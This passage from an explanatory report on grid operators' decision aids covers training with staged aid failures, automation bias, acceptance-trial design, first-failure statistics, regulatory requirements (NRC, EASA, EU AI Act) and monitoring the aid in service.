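Some simulator sessions should include failures of the aid itself. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this kind of training in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced failures of the aid in training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. The researchers warned that such training might not fully prevent complacency. In 2006, they had reported that people who had seen false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more, but paid no more attention to the system while the aid was silent.

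Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tried the opposite. They warned all 24 participants, who were engineering students, that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the test after training, the aid worked well for nine faults, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

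The training helped students notice faults that the aid missed. When the aid missed its first fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen it miss faults before. On the second missed fault, the rates were similar (22% and 18%), so the warned students had learned the same lesson from one miss. The benefit of the training was that operators would first experience a miss in the simulator instead of the plant.

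The training did not protect students against false diagnoses. About three-quarters of them followed the wrong advice, in roughly equal numbers from each group. They seem to have treated the alarm and the diagnosis separately, and learned to distrust only the one that had failed. The company would therefore have to stage failures of each of the aid's functions. Parasuraman and Manzey's view that training cannot prevent automation bias fits the results for false diagnoses, but seems too strong for missed faults.

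About a fifth of the students who followed the aid's false diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to recognize that it was wrong, so telling them to check more would not have helped. They may have needed to understand the system better, which they could learn to do by diagnosing faults without the aid.

The students also took the test on the same day as the training, so nobody knows whether the training's effect lasts for months. The company could find out by simulating a fault that the automation misses six months after training, without telling operators which session will include it.

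None of this training makes up for what Dana never learned. Casner and colleagues stress that their reassuring findings about hand flying apply only to pilots who had once mastered it, and might not hold if airlines cut back basic training. The safest course is for new operators to run the simulated grid without the aid until they can pass the test that Owen's generation took. They could still use the aid for explanations during that time, as the more successful programmers did. The company would have to pay for longer training and keep someone on staff who can still teach it.

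## Testing whether operators can cope when the aid fails

An operator with good displays and regular training may still be unable to cope when her aid fails, and the company can only find this out safely in a simulator. An acceptance trial is a test with pass marks set in advance, which the company runs before it relies on an aid.

### Choosing operators and scenarios

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects a power company to test a new control room with its people, software, equipment and procedures working together. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) describes what its staff look for in such a test. Much of it would also suit tests of an aid for grid operators.

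The people in the trial should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers, and they should vary in age, skill and experience as the whole workforce does. The NRC excludes members of the design organisation and anyone who took part in an earlier evaluation, and warns against picking the best crews. A failure is less likely to surprise volunteers who tried the prototype, because they know where it went wrong. The grid company will be tempted to use them because they are keen and already know the screens. The people running the trial should not have designed the aid.

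The NRC also warns against favouring scenarios that are likely to go well, easy to set up or familiar from the procedures. A small pilot will show whether the scenarios work, but the company has to run it with operators who won't be in the trial.

### Letting habits form

An operator may check everything an aid tells her on her first day with it, but the company needs to know what she will do after months in which it has nearly always been right. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision-support software. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they keep using it.

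Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring four effects. For example, in a hypothetical trial of the grid aid, the company randomly assigns operators to four groups and compares their switching decisions in the third month.

| Group | Months 1 and 2 | Month 3 | Correct decisions in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No aid | No aid | 80% |
| New | No aid | Aid | 88% |
| Regular | Aid | Aid | 85% |
| Withdrawn | Aid | No aid | 70% |

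The immediate effect is the difference between new users and people who never had the aid, a gain of 8 percentage points. It is the only effect a one-day trial would have found. The habituation effect is the difference between regular and new users, a loss of 3 points. The global effect is the sum of these two, a gain of 5 points for regular users over people who never had the aid. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the aid and people who never had it. Here it is a loss of 10 points, which would be evidence of deskilling.

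To follow these effects over time, Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge", in which some people always have the aid, some never have it, and the rest either gain it or lose it at staggered times. Their illustration has 20 people and five periods.

A cheaper design shows each person the aid for a random selection of decisions and hides it for the rest. But people who see the aid half the time don't develop the same habits as people who always see it. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the aid more as they use it more. If constant use raised agreement by 20 percentage points and the aid was right 95% of the time, a long trial of this design would underestimate the aid's benefit by 9 percentage points.

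The double wedge avoids this bias but needs many people. In simulations of growing agreement, it needed about 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than the less demanding design when the habit was strong, and several thousand when it was weak. The grid company in these examples has only 20 operators. The paper also contains no data from real operators, and it assumes that the aid never changes and that each decision concerns a new case. On a grid, one switching action changes the next problem, so the company should start every test session from the same state. It can still use the four comparisons, for example by introducing the aid to one control room at a time.

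A more serious problem is that average accuracy can improve while operators stop thinking. Suppose each decision has two options, the aid is right 95% of the time, and operators agree with it 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They will be right 77% of the time: 76% from accepting good advice and 1% from rejecting bad advice. If they start to agree every time, they will be right 95% of the time but will never catch an error. The trial therefore has to score operators separately on the cases where the aid fails.

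The NRC wants training to continue until performance is stable from one session to the next. The company could similarly let operators use the aid until their habits are stable before testing them. Habits would count as stable once the time operators take to accept a recommendation and the share of recommendations they check have stopped changing. During those months, the aid should only give advice, and the protective equipment must not depend on it.

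### Measuring awareness before the failure

The company should measure operators' situation awareness (SA) before anything goes wrong, because afterwards their answers will partly reflect the alarms and their own mistakes. With a simulator, it can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which involves freezing the simulation and questioning operators about what is happening. If the freezes happened only just before faults, operators would soon learn to expect trouble, so every session should include several freezes, with questions about the whole grid.

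These scores help explain failures. An operator who knew the state of the grid but acted too late may need practice, a clearer procedure or more time. A better display would not help her much.

### Three different faults

The company should stage three separate faults. The comparison group has never used the aid and faces the same grid at the same moment.

| Fault | In the simulator | What the operator has to do | What the comparison group faces |
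|---|---|---|---|
| The aid disappears | It stops on a busy afternoon, with two lines near their limits | Work out the state of the grid and relieve both lines unaided | The same two lines |
| The aid gives wrong advice | It recommends opening the Northfield breaker because a faulty sensor reports Eastgate closed | Reject the advice and find a safe action | The same faulty reading, with no recommendation |
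| The grid fails while the aid works | Several solar farms cut their output together | Notice the loss and use the aid's correct figures to restore supply | The same loss, without the aid |

Operators who can handle one of these faults may not handle the others. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's fault-diagnosis experiment, practice with faults that the aid missed did not protect students from its false diagnoses. In their disputed nuclear experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning staged only a plant failure with a working aid, so the results could not show how crews would manage without one.

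Without the comparison group, the company might blame the aid for every error. Suppose 20 of 30 operators with the aid open the Northfield breaker, and 8 of 30 without it do the same because the faulty sensor misled them. The aid's advice then accounts for about 12 of the 20 errors, and the company should also repair its sensors.

### One surprise for each operator

Once operators have seen the aid fail, they will be more alert to further failures. In Bahner's experiment, students who had only been warned that the aid could fail were far more likely to overlook the first fault it missed than the second. An average of the two rates would not accurately describe operators facing their first failure or those who have already seen one.

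Each operator therefore provides only one first-failure result. The company can test her on the other two faults later, but it should report those results separately, as evidence about operators who already expect failures. It should choose at random which fault each operator faces first.

Keeping the failure secret takes some planning. Operators know that things go wrong in simulators, so they should first have several sessions in which nothing does. They may also tell each other about the failure. Wang and Baiocchi assume that one person's experience with the aid doesn't affect another's decisions, and suggest assigning whole sites to each condition when it might. The grid company could also run all the failure sessions within a few days and ask operators not to discuss them until the last one is over.

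### Detection, recovery and outcome

Testers should record when the operator first says or does something that shows she has noticed the fault, when she brings every line back within its limits, and what happens in between. An operator may notice the fault within five seconds and still lose a line. If she notices late and a drop in demand brings the lines back within their limits, testers should not count that as a recovery.

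The NRC asks companies to state in advance whether each measure decides if the design passes or only helps to explain the result. They must also give the basis for each criterion, which can be an engineering requirement, an existing system accepted as good enough, the record of several earlier systems, or expert judgement. In the takeover example, the 40-second limit is an engineering requirement because Line 7 would disconnect after that time. The comparison group provides a benchmark. The SA score should probably only help to explain results, because nobody knows what score is high enough.

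The NRC also asks for a margin of error, since performance may vary more in service than in a test. If the slowest operator takes 39 seconds to relieve Line 7, the company should not treat that as a comfortable pass.

### What thirty successes prove

Suppose 30 operators each meet the same fault for the first time and all of them recover. If the true rate of failure to recover is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

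p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The company can therefore be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of such operators would fail to recover. If one of the 30 failed, the upper limit would rise to about 15%.

If the company divides the 30 operators equally among the three faults, the upper limit on the failure rate for each fault rises to 26%, because that rate is still compatible with ten successes out of ten. The same limit applies if the operators work in ten crews of three, because each crew produces only one result. To show that fewer than 1% would fail to cope, the company would need 299 results from operators or crews facing a fault for the first time, all of them successful.

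Comparisons between groups are also weak. If all 30 people in the comparison group recover but only 27 of the 30 aid users do, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four.

A trial of this size is much better at exposing a bad arrangement than at proving a good one. If 20% of operators would fail to recover, the chance of 30 successes in a row is about one in 800. Recovery times add some information, because a group that finishes with 20 seconds to spare is more reassuring than one that finishes with two seconds. But the rare operator who freezes or misreads the map may not fit the pattern of the other operators' times.

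The grid company has 20 operators, too few to run even a trial of this size alone. It could pool results with other companies that use the same aid if their screens and training are similar. If a failed takeover would do so much harm that even a 10% chance of one is unacceptable, the company should rely on separate protective equipment, because it will never have enough operators to prove that they are reliable enough.

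### What regulators require

The NRC, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the EU's AI Act cover different systems, and their texts differ in legal force.

| Text | Status in autumn 2026 | Evidence about operators |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG-0711, revision 3 (November 2012) | Guidance for NRC reviewers, not legally binding | Measured performance of representative operators in a simulator |
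| EASA's AI guidance and proposed specifications | Third issue of the guidance and the specifications both still proposals | Authorities should ask whether the human role is realistic, including in abnormal operations |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply | The design must make effective human oversight possible |

The NRC asks for the most direct evidence. Its reviewers expect tests showing that operators can complete their tasks in the time available, with "effective situational awareness" and an acceptable workload. The test scenarios should include diagnosing faults in automated systems and taking manual control. A company must resolve any failure on a pass/fail measure before NRC staff will accept the design.

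Even so, a company could meet these criteria and learn little about how crews handle an aid's first failure. Each crew works through a range of scenarios, so most faults come after earlier ones have made the crew more alert. Training until performance is stable also doesn't reproduce the effects of relying on an aid for months. The pass mark doesn't have to be based on a comparison with the old system.

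The second issue of EASA's guidance, published in March 2024, covered "human-AI teaming", EASA's term for systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), these were meant to prepare for future requirements on AI assistance and teaming. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the guidance, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). This issue extends to operations where the human may be remote or absent.

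In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested asking applicants whether their validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and unusual conditions, and how they have dealt with alerts, override and training. An applicant could answer with a first-failure trial, but the questions don't require one.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The system must be designed so that they can understand its limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The Act's high-risk uses include safety components in the supply of electricity, so the grid aid might well qualify. A supplier could cite clear instructions, a confidence display and a stop button as evidence of compliance without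 showing that any operator presses the button in time. A strict regulator could argue that such evidence is needed to show that oversight is effective, but the article does not require a trial with operators.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July, had postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A company that installs an aid before then must decide for itself how much evidence it wants.

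### Monitoring the aid in service

The results of an acceptance trial become less relevant as operators' habits change, new people join and the supplier updates the software. The NRC wants companies to keep checking that operators still perform at the level they reached during validation, but does not expect them to repeat the whole validation periodically. It suggests, for example, looking for declining performance during regular simulator training, before the decline affects safety.

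Logged overrides are the easiest evidence to collect, but the total can mislead. Suppose the grid aid makes 1,000 recommendations each quarter, 20 of them wrong. In the first quarter, operators reject 16 of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones. A year later, they reject 6 wrong ones and 10 right ones. The share of errors they catch has fallen from 80% to 30%, but a manager who sees only that overrides fell from 46 to 16 may conclude that operators have learned to trust a good aid. Someone therefore has to work out afterwards which recommendations were wrong, including wrong ones that operators accepted and that caused no harm.

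A near miss occurs when an operator accepts an error by the aid but no harm results, such as when a technician stops a wrong switching action by telephone. Near misses show which safeguard worked and how close the company came to relying on luck. The company can count them only if people report them, so a fall in reports may just mean that operators have become afraid of blame.

Twice a year, the company could ask every operator the SA questions from the trial and test them with an unannounced fault in the simulator. Operators will be less surprised than they were the first time, so they will tend to do better than they would in a true first failure, which makes a poor result a serious warning.

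Updates to the aid need their own tests. The NRC calls for a new validation when a change may affect operators' tasks or the demands on them, and accepts that minor changes may not need one. Retraining the model without changing the screen can look like a minor change even though the model then fails in different cases. After each update, the company should at least stage the wrong-advice fault again, using cases in which the new version fails and the old one did not. If an update lets the aid open breakers that it previously only recommended opening, the company should repeat the whole trial.

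The company should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the aid, because after a year of savings it will be easy to explain away bad news. It should withdraw the aid if an operator could not take over in a real emergency, if the supplier changed the software without notice, or if operators now accept wrong advice about as often as right advice. Simulator results need a numerical limit. If the company can tolerate a failure rate of 2%, then at that rate two or more of its 20 operators would fail by chance in about 6% of test rounds, so two failures justify an investigation. Three or more would fail in fewer than 1% of rounds, so three failures should lead the company to restrict the aid.

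Switching the aid off overnight could cause the accident the company is trying to prevent, because operators would have to work without it after losing the skill to do so. Unless the aid is doing immediate harm, the company should first stop it from acting, then from recommending, and put extra people on each shift while operators practise in the simulator. The company needs to keep enough trained staff for this from the start, or it will have no safe way to withdraw the aid.
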